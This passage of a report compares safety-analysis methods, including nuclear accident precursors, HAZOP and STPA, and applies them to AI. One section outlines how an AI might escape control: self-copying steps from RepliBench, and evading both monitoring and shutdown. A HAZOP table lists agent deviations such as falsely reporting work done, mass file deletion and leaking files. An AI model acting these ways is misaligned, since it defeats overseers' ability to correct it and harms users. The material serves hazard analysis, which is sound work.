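| Operators' response | Cut back emergency cooling | Cut back emergency cooling |
| Leak lasted | About 20 minutes | Over 2 hours |
| Result | No serious damage | Severe core damage |

Both crews cut the emergency cooling because of a misleading gauge. With the valve open, pressure fell and water in the reactor began to boil. The steam pushed water up into the pressurizer, so the level there rose while the reactor was losing water. Operators had no gauge for the water level around the fuel. They had been trained never to let the pressurizer fill completely, because they would lose the steam cushion. At Three Mile Island, they reduced the emergency flow from 1,000 gallons a minute to less than 100.

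The Three Mile Island operators also thought the relief valve had closed, but the light in the control room showed only that the control system had sent a signal to close it. More than 100 alarms went off early in the accident, and the computer printing them out fell more than an hour behind. The President's Commission found that if the operators had left the emergency cooling alone, the core would have survived even with the valve open. Mike Derivan, the shift supervisor at Davis-Besse in 1977, later defended the crew in an article titled *TMI Operators Took Actions They Were Trained to Take*.

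Davis-Besse's fuel gave off much less decay heat than Three Mile Island's because the plant was new and running at low power, and its crew closed the block valve much sooner. The commission cited an estimate that at most a few tons of Three Mile Island's fuel had liquefied. When engineers examined the inside of the reactor in the 1980s, they found that about half the core had melted and roughly 20 tons had flowed to the bottom of the steel vessel.

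The accident at Three Mile Island ruined the reactor but was a near miss for the people living nearby. The reactor vessel held, and between 13 and 17 curies of radioactive iodine escaped to the environment, compared with about 7.5 million that stayed in the reactor's cooling system.

### Why the warnings did not reach operators

Several people had understood the danger before the Three Mile Island accident. Bert Dunn, an engineer at Babcock & Wilcox, wrote an internal memo about the Davis-Besse event in February 1978. He thought it quite possible, "perhaps probable", that if the reactor had been at full power, the core would have lost its water cover, possibly damaging the fuel. He wanted the company to give operators clear instructions not to shut off the emergency cooling too early.

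In January, an NRC official had pointed out that the same mistake was likely. Carlyle Michelson, an engineer at the Tennessee Valley Authority (a large electricity producer), separately worked out that the pressurizer level could rise while the reactor lost water. Babcock & Wilcox received his analysis in April 1978 and took nine months to respond. The NRC and its advisory committee on reactor safety also had the analysis.

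None of this reached the control room at Three Mile Island. Dunn's proposal went to the department at Babcock & Wilcox that dealt with plant owners. A manager there worried that leaving the pumps on might fill the system completely and damage it, and in August 1978 he asked another department about this. The company still had not settled the question when the accident happened. By then, relief valves had stuck open nine times at Babcock & Wilcox plants, and the company had not told its customers about those failures either.

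The manager's question was reasonable, but nobody was responsible for making sure someone answered it. People at the company and the NRC could pass a concern to the next office and consider their part done.

Later events suggest that operators learned from Three Mile Island. In February 1980 an electrical fault at Crystal River in Florida, another Babcock & Wilcox plant, opened the relief valve and left it open. About 70% of the affected instruments were dead or inaccurate, and the operators decided they did not know enough to stop the emergency cooling. Around 43,000 gallons of water spilled into the containment building, but the core was safe. In June 1985 Davis-Besse lost feedwater, an operator's error disabled the emergency supply, and the relief valve again failed to close properly. The crew closed the block valve and restored feedwater.

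So recurrence prevention worked once people had seen a ruined core. The instruction that would have saved it was already in Dunn's memo.

### The Accident Sequence Precursor programme

After the Three Mile Island accident, the NRC set up a programme to look for precursors at every US nuclear power plant. Owners must report certain failures and unplanned shutdowns. Idaho National Laboratory screens the reports, and NRC analysts examine any that might matter.

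The analysts use a computer model of the particular plant, built from event trees like the one above but far larger. They mark whatever failed as failed, but leave equipment that worked at its normal probability of failing, so that good luck on the day doesn't lower the estimated risk. The model then calculates the conditional core damage probability, which is the chance of core damage given the failures that occurred.

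Sometimes staff discover that a safeguard had been broken for months, even though the plant had no upset. Analysts then calculate how much the fault added to the chance of core damage while it lasted. Suppose a plant normally has a 1 in 100,000 chance of core damage a year, and a broken backup generator raises this to 5 in 100,000. Three months with the broken generator adds a quarter of the difference, or 1 in 100,000.

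The programme's thresholds are:

- **Precursor:** at least 1 in 1,000,000.
- **Important precursor:** at least 1 in 10,000.
- **Significant precursor:** at least 1 in 1,000. The NRC reports these to Congress.

The threshold for counting an actual upset as a precursor may be higher. The analysts calculate the risk if that plant lost both its feedwater and its main means of condensing steam, with no chance of restoring them. If that risk is above 1 in 1,000,000, it becomes the threshold.

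On 24 July 2024, Unit 1 of the South Texas Project lost its connection to the electricity grid. The reactor shut down, and its diesel generators and backup feedwater pumps started as they should. To rate the event, analysts treat the loss of grid power as certain and add up the probabilities of the ways the remaining safeguards could also have failed. The result was 4 in 1,000,000, which made the event a precursor. A transformer fire at the Waterford plant in Louisiana that March scored higher, at 6 in 1,000,000, but did not count as a precursor because Waterford's own threshold was 18 in 1,000,000.

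According to the *Accident Sequence Precursor Program 2024 Annual Report* (Hunter, 2025), plant owners filed 165 event reports in 2024. Screening removed 141. The other 24 yielded nine precursors, and an inspection found a tenth that no event report had covered. There were 74 precursors from 2015 to 2024, the lowest total for any ten-year period since the programme began.

The number of precursors alone is a poor measure of risk. Hunter calculates that two of the 74, both losses of grid power, account for about 65% of the combined risk. That combined risk shows no significant trend over the decade. Diesel generator failures have become more common among precursors, with 16 in three years, equalling the record set in 1990–92.

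### How well the estimates have held up

One can roughly check the programme's probabilities by adding them up and comparing the total with the number of actual cases of core damage. For example, ten events that each had a 10% chance of core damage should together produce about one case.

The NRC lists 28 significant precursors from the start of 1973 to the eve of the Three Mile Island accident. Their probabilities of core damage add up to about 0.9, and one core was damaged, at Three Mile Island. The NRC leaves that accident off the list because core damage actually occurred. The probabilities for the 21 significant precursors from May 1979 to 2002 add up to about 0.11, and none of them led to core damage. The list has no later entries up to July 2024. The NRC's *Report to Congress on Abnormal Occurrences Fiscal Year 2025* (2026) includes no event at a commercial nuclear plant, which implies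 that there were no significant precursors that year either.

These totals fit the record well, but the test is weak. The NRC calculated the ratings for the 1970s after it knew about Three Mile Island. The first total also depends heavily on how analysts judged two events, which account for 0.7 of it. They were the 1975 fire at Browns Ferry in Alabama and a 1978 instrument failure at Rancho Seco in California that led operators to think a steam generator still had water. Finally, by the rule of three, the absence of accidents since 1979 is compatible at 95% confidence with an expected count of up to 3, about 27 times the NRC's figure.

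The ranking is more troubling because the 1977 Davis-Besse event, the closest precursor to Three Mile Island, has a rating of 1 in 1,000, among the lowest of the 28. A regulator who worked through the list from the top would have reached it near the end. The rating may be low partly because it describes how close Davis-Besse came to core damage that day. Dunn had asked what the same mistake would do at full power, and that question turned out to be more useful.

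Most of the NRC's models still do not include fires or floods inside the plant, although the agency finished adding earthquakes to all of them in 2017 and high winds in 2020. Analysts assess those fires and floods separately, often without a precise number. Yet the highest-rated precursor on the list is the Browns Ferry fire. At Fukushima in Japan in 2011, a tsunami knocked out nearly all the backup generators at once, and three reactors melted down. If a tree gives each generator its own small chance of failure and has no branch for the flood, that accident will look almost impossible.

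### The collision near Washington

On 29 January 2025 an American Airlines jet approaching Reagan National Airport collided with an Army helicopter over the Potomac River, killing all 67 people on the two aircraft. Seeing how a near miss there could become a disaster didn't require a complicated model, as it did for the nuclear engineers, because the aircraft only had to pass a little closer to each other.

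The NTSB reviewed data that the FAA already held, covering October 2021 to December 2024. It found 15,214 occasions on which an airliner and a helicopter near the airport came within one nautical mile horizontally and 400 feet vertically, or about 13 a day. In 85 cases they came within 1,500 feet horizontally and 200 feet vertically.

A helicopter flying along the eastern bank at the route's maximum permitted height of 200 feet could pass only about 75 feet below an airliner descending to one of the runways. Anyone with a chart and the standard angle of descent could have identified this hazard before the first close encounter. The route relied on pilots seeing and avoiding each other, including at night.

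In March 2025 the NTSB issued an urgent recommendation to close that part of the route whenever the runway was in use, and the FAA restricted helicopters there within days. Progress on a broader remedy has been slower. Since 2020 the FAA has required aircraft in most controlled airspace to broadcast their position, but not to carry equipment that receives other aircraft's broadcasts. The NTSB (2026) simulated the accident with a receiver that gives spoken alerts and found that it would have warned the airliner's crew 59 seconds before the collision and again at 35 seconds.

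The NTSB had recommended such receivers before the accident. Its year-long investigation produced 74 findings and 50 recommendations, including one that the FAA require receivers wherever it requires broadcasts. In February 2026 the board told House leaders that it could not support their proposed ALERT Act, because the bill would fully implement too few of its recommendations and would not require the receivers.

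Before the accident at Three Mile Island, the people who understood the danger had failed to get an instruction to operators. The FAA had not moved the route near Washington despite 15,214 close encounters. In both cases, someone also needed the duty to decide when the evidence was sufficient and the authority to act on it, because collecting more reports would not have solved either problem.

### Is there an event tree for losing control of AI?

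A near miss counts as a precursor only if somebody has a model of how it could have led to disaster. Without one, nobody can tell which safeguards remained or how likely they were to fail. For AI, the disaster considered here is loss of control, in which people can no longer correct an AI system or shut it down.

Parts of such a model exist. An event tree could start with an AI agent inside a company trying to gain access it should not have, then branch on whether monitoring software flags the attempt, whether anyone reads the warning in time, and whether that person can cut off the agent's access. A developer can test each of these steps and count the failures. Researchers have also broken some longer paths into steps. RepliBench, a set of tests that the UK's AI Security Institute published in 2025, covers what an AI system would need to do to copy itself beyond its developer's control: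 obtain resources, get hold of the model's files, install them on other computers and stay there.

The later branches are much less certain. Researchers disagree about which steps would have to follow one copy's escape before people could no longer regain control, and they have no failure rates for those steps. Any single estimate of the chance that a particular incident would lead to an unrecoverable outcome would therefore be mostly opinion.

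An AI system's safeguards are also likely to depend on each other more than a reactor's do. At Three Mile Island, one mistaken belief defeated both the block valve and the emergency cooling. An AI system that was trying to avoid oversight might get past both monitoring and shutdown, so multiplying their separate failure rates would greatly understate the chance that both fail. The rates may also go out of date whenever a developer replaces the model.

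AI developers could still borrow one of the NRC's simplifications. Its programme stops its analysis at core damage, a definite physical state that comes before the worst outcomes and can occur without them, and doesn't try to calculate deaths or the contamination of a city. An AI programme could similarly stop at the point where a copy of a model is running somewhere its developer cannot delete it. Analysts could then rate incidents by the safeguards that remained before that point, without having to agree on what would follow.

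Dunn's question is even easier to apply to AI, because it doesn't require probabilities. After an AI incident, investigators could ask what the same behaviour would have led to in a more capable model, or in one with access to more systems. They would need to send the answer to someone obliged to act on it, because AI companies can miss warnings too, as OpenAI did before a 2026 accident involving Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

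## HAZOP: searching a design for deviations before it runs

An event tree contains only the paths to an accident that somebody has thought of. Chemical engineers usually search for such paths with a hazard and operability study, or HAZOP. A team goes through a design one part at a time and asks how each part could deviate from its design intent, the written statement of what it is supposed to do. The team can do this before the plant is built, without waiting for something to fail.

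### From ICI to the rest of the industry

HAZOP began in 1964 at the large British company Imperial Chemical Industries (ICI). ICI already used a technique called critical examination to question management decisions, and a production manager named Ken Gee tried it on the design of a new phenol plant. Three people met three days a week for four months and found many hazards and operating problems that they would not have foreseen otherwise, according to Flavell-While's *Trevor Kletz*, a profile of the ICI safety adviser who later did much to promote the method.

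Failures at ICI pushed the company to develop HAZOP. Crawley (2018), in *HAZOP, Yesterday, Today, Tomorrow*, recalls that one new ICI plant took about three years to reach full capacity, and that the company abandoned another within six months of starting it up. ICI also had fatal fires in 1965, 1966 and 1967. A team using HAZOP did not need to have seen a particular failure before to look for it in a design.

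The method spread after a disaster at another company's plant. At Flixborough in Lincolnshire, Nypro made a raw material for nylon by heating cyclohexane, a flammable liquid, under pressure in a row of six reactors. In March 1974 staff found a crack in the fifth reactor, so they removed the reactor and connected the fourth to the sixth with a temporary pipe resting on scaffolding. The pipe gave way during a restart on 1 June. The escaping vapour exploded and killed 28 people, including all 18 in the control room.

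Nobody had made a drawing of the pipe or tested it under pressure, according to *Flixborough (Nypro UK) Explosion 1st June 1974*, a summary by Britain's Health and Safety Executive. Flexible bellows connected the pipe to the reactors, but they were not designed to take the sideways force from the pressure inside. Turney (2014), in *Flixborough*, adds that the site's works engineer had left and that none of the senior staff, who thought they were doing a routine plumbing job, could recognise the problem.

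By then ICI routinely used HAZOP on new plants but had not taught it to outsiders. Although the method can find hazards without an accident, it owed much of its early spread to the explosion. The first public course, with ICI tutors, came shortly afterward and was fully booked, according to C&I's *Safety first* (2016). Within months, an article in a new safety journal called for a HAZOP of every plant modification, however minor. The industry's trade association published a guide in 1977. Pasman and Rogers, in *HAZOP*, call the method a cornerstone of the hazard studies that American and European rules require.

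Turney thinks reviewing modifications in this way, together with sound design rules, would almost certainly have prevented the disaster. The design rules would probably have helped more, because a HAZOP of the pipe would mostly have covered flow, pressure and temperature, and Nypro had nobody on site to notice the sideways force. But a HAZOP team needs a drawing to work from, and making one would have shown that the two ends of the pipe were at different heights, which the managers had missed.

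### How a study works

The team usually includes people who designed the plant and people who will run and maintain it. A leader who knows the method but did not work on the design takes them through five steps:

1. Divide the plant into sections called nodes, such as one vessel or the pipe between two vessels.
2. State the design intent of the node.
3. Combine a guide word with a parameter such as flow, temperature or pressure. "No" and "flow" give the deviation "no flow".
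4. Record what could cause the deviation, what would follow from it, and which safeguards already exist.
5. If the safeguards look too weak, record an action and who must carry it out.

The basic guide words are "no", "more", "less", "as well as", "part of", "reverse" and "other than". "As well as" means that something extra is present, such as water in an oil line, and "other than" means a complete substitution. Teams add words such as "early" and "late" for operations that happen in sequence.

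The number of combinations grows quickly. Suppose a design has 40 nodes with five parameters each, and the team applies seven guide words. That makes 1,400 deviations, which at five minutes each take about 117 hours. Pasman and Rogers recommend meeting for only half of each day because people tire, so the study would last about six weeks. This example is invented, but *Combining empirical knowledge and first principles qualitative and quantitative models in HAZOP* (Wu and Lind, 2017) gives a similar figure of six to eight weeks for a major new refinery unit.

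Teams can save time by skipping combinations that make no sense, although they may then skip one that matters. Crawley also advises leaders not to point out a problem themselves, even one they have seen before, because doing so can discourage the team.

### A cooled batch reactor

Consider a reactor with this design intent: "Feed reagent B into the vessel over two hours while cooling water holds the mixture at 60°C." Part of the team's worksheet might look like this:

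| Deviation | Possible cause | Consequence | Existing safeguard | Action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No cooling | Water pump stops | Mixture overheats and may run away | Temperature alarm, relief valve | Stop the feed automatically if water stops |
| Less cooling | Dirt in the cooling jacket | Same, but more slowly | Temperature alarm | Measure how much cooling a full batch needs |
| Late cooling | Operator starts the feed before the water | Reaction is already too fast when water arrives | Written procedure | Lock the feed valve until water is flowing |
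| More cooling | Water valve sticks open | B collects without reacting, then reacts all at once | None | Stop the feed if the mixture gets too cold |
| Wrong material | Mislabelled drum | Unknown without a test | Label check | Test likely mix-ups in the laboratory |

The guide words are useful because they lead a team to consider deviations that sound safe, such as "more cooling", which it might never raise if it only discussed its worries. C&I describes accidents in which a reaction fails to start because the vessel is too cold or the stirrer has stopped, so reagent accumulates. When an operator corrects the fault, the reagent gives off heat faster than the cooling can remove it.

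The team can find most of the causes by studying the drawings and the operating procedure, but the consequences depend on the chemistry. Suppose the complete reaction releases 200 kilojoules per kilogram of mixture, and it takes 2 kilojoules to warm a kilogram by 1°C. If all of B is present but unreacted when the cooling fails, and no heat escapes, the temperature rises by 200 ÷ 2 = 100°C, to 160°C. If only a fifth of B is present but unreacted and the feed stops, the rise is 20°C.

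Whether 160°C is dangerous depends on the mixture. If it begins to decompose at 140°C, releasing more heat and gas, the vessel may burst. If it is stable well above 160°C, the company may lose only the batch. The drawings would be the same in both cases, so the team must already know that the mixture can run away. Otherwise the team may record "batch spoiled" as the consequence of "no cooling" and move on.

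ICI ran into the same limit. In the early 1970s, after explosions and near misses in batch processes at several companies, it set up a group in Manchester to study runaway reactions. The group often had to build its own equipment. According to C&I, chemists could not easily measure the heat of a reaction until automated instruments appeared in the late 1980s.

The Louisville HAZOP of 2008 failed at this step because the team did not know how fast hot sugar could decompose. A team can use a HAZOP to identify which fact it needs, as long as someone on the team suspects that the fact matters.

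### How much a HAZOP misses

Nobody can calculate what share of a plant's possible failures a HAZOP finds, because nobody has a complete list of them. Researchers have measured some narrower things.

Engineers can check whether a HAZOP team noticed the safeguards a plant already has by comparing the team's list with the drawings. *Assessing the completeness of safeguard identification in hazards and operability (HAZOP) studies* (2025) did this for 16 studies of similar oil and gas facilities in Indonesia. The completeness of the lists varied significantly with the leader's experience and with how consistently the team applied the method. Later reviews of a plant also tended to list more of its safeguards. These findings are good evidence that the people doing a HAZOP affect its quality, but a team could list every alarm and valve and still miss a hazard, because hazards are not marked on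 the drawings.

Accidents also reveal faults in hazard studies. Wu and Lind list 17 ways a hazard study can go wrong and illustrate 12 of them with Chemical Safety Board investigations. Some teams had used outdated drawings or counted on alarms that did not work. The team at the Texas City refinery had not considered start-up, which was when the 2005 explosion happened. The most common fault, found in four of the cases, was ignoring earlier incidents.

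The list includes T2, where investigators found no evidence of a HAZOP, so it is partly a list of missing knowledge. It also omits every hazard that a team found and removed, so it can't be used to calculate a failure rate. But it suggests that HAZOP teams depend on past failures more than the method strictly requires. The standard British guide tells teams to read accident databases before they begin, and Crawley, who co-wrote it, complains that they spend too little time on this.

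Crawley also describes a success from 1984, when a team studying drilling on the Clyde oil platform realised that a surge of gas could blow out the liquid seal in a vessel that separates gas from drilling mud. The designers made the seal deeper. In 2010 gas blew out a seal of the same kind on the Deepwater Horizon rig in the Gulf of Mexico and spread into the drilling area. Crawley thinks this change and another from the Clyde study could have reduced the damage there.

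In another of Crawley's cases, a water tank on an offshore platform collapsed. Investigators were baffled until they ran a HAZOP, which showed that water trapped in a vent pipe could have sealed it and let a vacuum form. Crawley doubts that a HAZOP before the accident would have found this. The investigators knew that the tank had failed, so they kept looking until they found an explanation.

It is less clear how far two teams studying the same plant would agree. Rushton, Gowers and colleagues surveyed ten companies for *Hazard and Operability Study of Offshore Installations* and found that most had altered the 1977 guidelines in their own ways. Some recorded every guide word, while others recorded only the problems that led to an action. If a hazard is missing from the shorter record, a later reader cannot tell whether the team dismissed it or never thought of it. Companies also differed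 over which modifications needed a study, and Rushton and colleagues warned that a modification's size or cost is a poor guide to its danger. But they compared practices rather than findings. Measuring agreement would require giving two teams the same drawings and comparing what they find.

Flavell-While reports that deaths at ICI fell from 7 to 2.5 per 100 million working hours between 1968 and 1982. Deaths from process accidents, the kind HAZOP is meant to prevent, fell from about 4 to almost none. Nobody can say how much HAZOP contributed, because during the same period ICI also circulated safety newsletters, set numerical safety targets and began reducing its stocks of dangerous materials.

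Pasman and Rogers report that only about 10% to 30% of the scenarios from one early computer program for carrying out HAZOPs were correct and useful. For language models, *Can large language models automate the HAZOP process without human intervention?* (2026) found that between 19% and 37% of scenarios were valid. The models tested date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may do better. These percentages measure how much of the output was wrong, not how many hazards the programs missed.

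Much of the practical advice comes from consultants' experience rather than measurement. Feltoe (2013), in *HAZOP failure*, blames poor studies mostly on too little time and on designs that nobody had properly reviewed beforehand. Feltoe also lists tired teams, defensive designers and bosses who intimidate everyone else. These causes are plausible, and the Indonesian results support the emphasis on good leaders. But Feltoe did not count how often each problem occurred or how many hazards it caused teams to miss.

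### Applying the guide words to an AI agent

An AI agent is a system, usually built around a language model, that carries out tasks by calling tools such as a file search or an email program. Suppose a company has an office agent that can search, move and delete files and send email. Its design intent is "the agent calls only permitted tools". A team could apply the guide words like this:

| Guide word | Deviation | Breaks the written rule? |
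|---|---|---|
| No | Calls no tool, but reports the task as done | No |
| More | Deletes 10,000 files when the user meant ten | No |
| As well as | Attaches a confidential file to an email along with the right one | No |
| Part of | Deletes an old file without first saving the new version | No |
| Reverse | Shares a folder it should have made private | No |
| Early | Sends an email before the user has approved it | No |
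| Other than | Calls a tool that is not on the list | Yes |

Only one of the seven deviations breaks the rule. The agent could do a lot of damage while calling only permitted tools, so the team should rewrite the intent to cover amounts, contents, order and approval. The team could find all this in an afternoon, before the agent had done anything wrong.

The team would also have to examine sequences of calls. An agent might be allowed both to read confidential files and to send email outside the company, and the harm might come only from doing one after the other. Advocates of STPA, a newer method, criticise HAZOP as weak on accidents like this, where every part works as intended.

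The team runs into difficulty when it looks for causes inside the model. For "no cooling" in the reactor, it can list and examine causes such as a stopped pump, a closed valve or a blocked pipe. For "deletes 10,000 files", some causes may lie in the instructions or the software around the model, but others lie inside the model, a network with billions of numbers adjusted during training. The developer may have written down how the whole model should behave, but nobody wrote down what any particular group of those numbers should do. Researchers can sometimes work out what part of a trained network does, but the team has no design intent to compare that with.

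The team can still treat the model as a single node, assume that it might produce any output at all, and study the software around it. A program that limits deletions to 20 an hour has a clear design intent, so the team can apply the guide words to it as they would to a valve. But the team also has to judge whether the model could get around that program, much as the reactor team had to judge whether the mixture could run away. Both questions have to be settled by running a test, because discussion can't answer them.

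### Published uses on machine learning

Few HAZOPs of machine-learning systems have been published, and most concern cameras or vehicles. In 2015, Zendel, Murschitz and colleagues applied the method to computer vision in *CV-HAZOP*, a year-long study. They followed the information from light sources and objects through the camera to the program that interprets the image. They combined 52 parameters with 17 guide words to produce 884 deviations. Some deviations had several meanings, so the final list had 947 entries, including a surface that reflects no light.

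The researchers then tested six programs that judge distance by comparing images from two cameras. The programs did worse than their average where the listed hazards were present, so the list identified real weaknesses. But of the seven places where the team looked for hazards, six were in the scene or the camera, where engineers can use physics and camera specifications to work out what should happen. The seventh was the program itself, which the team treated as a single part.

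Others have found the usual guide words too limited. *Identification of Potential Hazardous Events for an Unmanned Protective Vehicle* (2018) concluded that unmodified HAZOP did not seem to suit road vehicles because it had no guide words for an automated vehicle's tasks. Chambers (2025), in *A Risk Assessment Approach for Artificial Intelligence (AI) based Systems*, proposes the guide words "misinterpretation", "overconfidence" and "drift", and tries them on a hypothetical factory vehicle. One deviation identified using "misinterpretation" is that the vehicle mistakes a shiny floor for open space.

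These specialised guide words are helpful, but people chose them because they had already seen AI systems fail in those ways. Using "no" and "more" requires far fewer assumptions about what will go wrong. Each specialised word helps the method find familiar kinds of failure but does little to help it find unfamiliar ones.

Chambers, a scientist at HSE, also estimates how often the vehicle would hit something. In one example, a navigation error would cause a collision once in ten years if there were no safeguards, but there are four. Multiplying that rate by the safeguards' failure rates gives one collision in a million years, ten times better than the target. Chambers warns that the first safeguard, an automatic fault detector, may fail along with the navigation system if both learned from similar data. If the two always failed together, the estimate would only just meet the target. Two of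 the other safeguards rely on an alert operator, and if those also failed together, collisions would be ten times as frequent as the target allows.

Systems built on language models have received less attention. *From nuclear safety to LLM security* (2025) lists HAZOP among many risk-management strategies for them, but the worked examples in this section all involve machines that move or use computer vision.

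*A Hierarchical HAZOP-Like Safety Analysis for Learning-Enabled Systems* (Qi, Conmy and colleagues, 2022) examined the network itself in the most depth. It studied an underwater vehicle that uses a camera to find a dock, and analysed the vehicle, the process of building its vision model and the model's internal layers separately. At the first two levels, the analysis found specific problems with practical remedies. For example, if the camera sends no data, the vehicle can use sound instead, and if people label the training images wrongly, someone can check the labels.

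The entries for the network's internal layers were vaguer. One deviation was "wrong extracting", meaning some layers pick out the wrong features of an image. Its consequence was "wrong outputs", and a suggested cause was a badly chosen setting. An engineer can measure whether the vehicle finds the dock, but has no specification for which features those layers should extract.

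## STPA: searching a control structure, from missile defence to AI agents

A team using System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) examines the commands that pass between the parts of a system, including the people, and asks when giving or not giving each command would be dangerous. The team does not need a specification for every part. Nancy Leveson, an engineer at MIT, developed the method in the early 2000s because systems full of software can cause accidents even when every part works as designed.

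### Accidents in which nothing breaks

In one example from the handbook by Leveson and Thomas (2018), Navy aircraft were moving missiles from one place to another when a pilot, as part of a planned test, aimed at the aircraft in front and tried to fire a dummy missile. Apparently nobody involved knew that the software would substitute another missile if the chosen one was badly placed. An antenna stood between the dummy and the target, so the software fired a live missile from a better position. The pilot had followed instructions and the software had worked as designed.

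In another case, a car-rental company in Washington State fitted its cars with an anti-theft device that disabled them if they moved with the engine off, as they do on a ferry. When the ferries reached port, the rental cars would not start, and the whole ferry system stopped until tow trucks could remove them.

Leveson explains such accidents with STAMP (System-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes), which treats safety as a control problem. A controller may be a person, a program or an organisation. It sends commands to whatever it is supposed to keep safe, gets feedback, and chooses the next command using its process model, which is its picture of what is happening. If that picture is wrong, a competent controller can give a dangerous command. At Three Mile Island, a misleading indicator light gave the operators a wrong process model of the relief valve, although in that case a part had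 also failed.

Engineers can look for this kind of flaw in a design that has never hurt anyone, and Leveson thought they increasingly had to. She noted that a spacecraft may take ten years and up to a billion dollars to build. Leveson (2004) wrote that learning from accidents "needs to be supplemented with increasing emphasis on preventing the first ...".

### The four steps

*Engineering a Safer World* (Leveson, 2011) demonstrates STPA on a high-power electrical source behind a door. An automatic controller turns the power off when somebody opens the door and on again when they close it.

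The team first defines the losses, which are the outcomes it wants to avoid, and the hazards that could lead to them. Here the loss is an injury and the hazard is a person exposed to live power. The team then restates the hazard as a safety constraint, which is that the power must be off whenever the door is not fully closed. "Off when the door is open" would leave out the case in which the controller does not know the door's position.

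Next, the team draws the control structure, a diagram with a box for each controller, arrows down for commands and arrows up for feedback. In this example, a sensor sends the door's position to the controller, which switches the power.

The third step is to find the unsafe control actions. The team takes each command and considers four ways it could be dangerous:

| Command | Not given | Given | Wrong time or order | Stopped too soon or applied too long |
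|---|---|---|---|---|
| Power off | Door opens, power stays on | Not hazardous | Controller waits too long after the door opens | Does not apply |
| Power on | Not hazardous | Door is open | Door has not fully closed yet | Does not apply |

The last column matters for continuous commands, such as an instruction to a pilot to keep climbing until another aircraft has passed.

Finally, the team builds loss scenarios, which explain how each unsafe control action could happen. The door sensor might fail, the switch might never receive the command, or nobody may have told the people who wrote the software about the requirement.

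The scenarios then guide the design. The best remedy here is to run the circuit through the door, so that opening the door cuts the power and removes the hazard. If that is impractical, engineers could add a light that is lit only when the power is off, so that a burnt-out bulb does not make a live circuit look safe. The team also has to analyse each remedy, because it can introduce new hazards.

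The four questions closely resemble HAZOP's guide words "no", "other than", "early" and "late". HAZOP teams mostly apply these to flows and temperatures in a section of plant, whereas STPA teams ask about commands and feedback, so a manager's order to an operator goes in the same diagram as a signal to a valve.

### Missile defence, 2005

The US Missile Defense Agency gave STPA one of its first tests on a real system. The agency was joining radars, ships, command centres and interceptor missiles into a single Ballistic Missile Defense System. Many of these parts came from separate programmes that had done their own safety work, but combining them created new risks. The analysts studied the hazard of an interceptor being launched by mistake, because the agency needed to learn how this might happen before it did.

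*A System-Theoretic Hazard Analysis Methodology for a Non-advocate Safety Assessment* (Pereira, Lee and Howard, 2006) describes the work. Steven Pereira was the agency's safety officer for the system, and Grady Lee and Jeffrey Howard worked for Safeware Engineering, a Seattle company. Their diagram ran from commanders to operators, then to the fire-control software, the launch station and the interceptor's own computer. For each command, the analysts answered the four standard questions on a worksheet.

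The launch station rejected any launch order until it received the command "fire enable". Failing to give the command might spoil a mission but could not cause an accidental launch, so the analysts set that case aside. Giving it when there was no threat would leave the station ready to act on any mistaken launch order that followed.

The analysts then searched specifications, designs and test records, and interviewed developers, to find out whether each unsafe command could really occur. Their published examples come from a fictional system, for security reasons, but Leveson writes that the problems resemble some that they found in the real one:

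- The software sends "fire enable" when an operator releases the weapons and the radar has at least one active target. Operators choose the rules for when a target stops being active. If they switch off every rule, old targets stay active forever, and releasing the weapons by mistake enables firing with nothing to shoot at.
- Crews test the system with a simulated interceptor. When a live one replaces it, the fire-control software takes a moment to find out. A command meant for the test could reach the live launch station in that interval.

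No component fails in either case. *An Engineering Perspective on Avoiding Inadvertent Nuclear War* (Leveson, 2019) adds a third case. The "fire enable" and "fire disable" commands travel on separate channels, so a delay could make them arrive in the wrong order. The launch station would then stay ready to fire at a target that the system had since recognised as friendly.

According to Leveson's 2019 slides, *Engineering a Safer and More Secure World*, two people who did not know the system did the analysis in five months and found so many paths to an accidental launch that the agency delayed deployment by six months. Pereira and colleagues give neither figure, but report that managers used the results to decide which risks to accept and to plan fixes for the rest. A six-month delay would be strong evidence that the findings were serious, but the claim comes from Leveson, who invented the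 method and thanks Grady Lee by name in the dedication of her 2011 book.

Even so, this is a good example of a hazard analysis that relied on documents and on developers willing to answer questions, rather than on a previous accident. In the first example above, the specification required an "active" target without explaining what made a target active, so the analysts had to ask.

### Google's pilot

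Google already had a strong habit of trying to keep incidents from recurring. Its engineers write a report after each serious outage, and an account published by USENIX, an association for computing professionals, describes how they try to use each report to fix a whole class of incidents. Google first used STPA in 2020, according to speakers at SREcon 2025, a conference for engineers who keep large online services running. They recommended it for finding incidents "waiting to happen" in software that exists only as a design.

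*Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (Mylius, 2025) cites an early pilot in which two engineers, working part-time for five months, found defects in Google's systems. The analysis "would likely have prevented at least 4 major incidents" if the engineers had done it at the start.

That is a modest amount if the claim is right, but the claim is retrospective. People who already knew about the incidents judged whether the analysis would have stopped them, and a defect is much easier to connect to an outage once the outage has occurred. The claim also doesn't cover how many of the other defects would never have caused any trouble. John Thomas, one of the pilot's two authors, also co-wrote the STPA handbook. Google has enough outages to run a fairer test by writing down what an STPA predicts and then counting how many of the next year's incidents it predicted.

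In an article on teaching STPA, Google reports that people found it very hard to learn to draw a useful control structure in a two-day workshop, mainly because they struggled to choose the right level of detail. The diagrams were still useful, because teams new to STPA often discovered from them that some of their feedback was missing or inadequate. Developers usually design the command path carefully and spend much less time on the feedback.

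### Comparisons with older methods

The main alternatives to STPA are HAZOP, fault trees and failure modes and effects analysis (FMEA). In an FMEA, engineers list the ways each component can fail and work out what would follow. Leveson and Thomas write that in every comparison, STPA found all the accident scenarios the older methods found and many more, at much lower cost.

Leveson's slides summarise some of these comparisons. The Electric Power Research Institute in the US compared STPA, HAZOP, FMEA and two other methods on a nuclear plant. The plant had once had an accident that the analysts did not know about, and only the two graduate students using STPA found it, after two weeks of work. For a recalled medical device, a team of experts using a version of FMEA had taken months or years to find just over 70 causes of accidents. One person with moderate expertise found more than 175 within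 weeks using STPA.

The nuclear experiment is more convincing than Google's pilot because its analysts were not told about the accident, but it covered only one accident at one plant. The medical comparison is weaker because a longer list of causes is not necessarily better. Someone would have to check how many of the extra 100 were realistic.

A naval case comes closer to a real prediction. Two escort vessels with automatic positioning collided with each other twice during tests. Lieutenant Blake Abrecht analysed the system with STPA and found scenarios the official analysis had missed. By Leveson's account, an admiral rejected the findings, saying the Navy had used probabilistic risk assessment for 40 years and it worked fine. Within two months of entering service, a vessel hit a submarine in one of the ways Abrecht's analysis had described.

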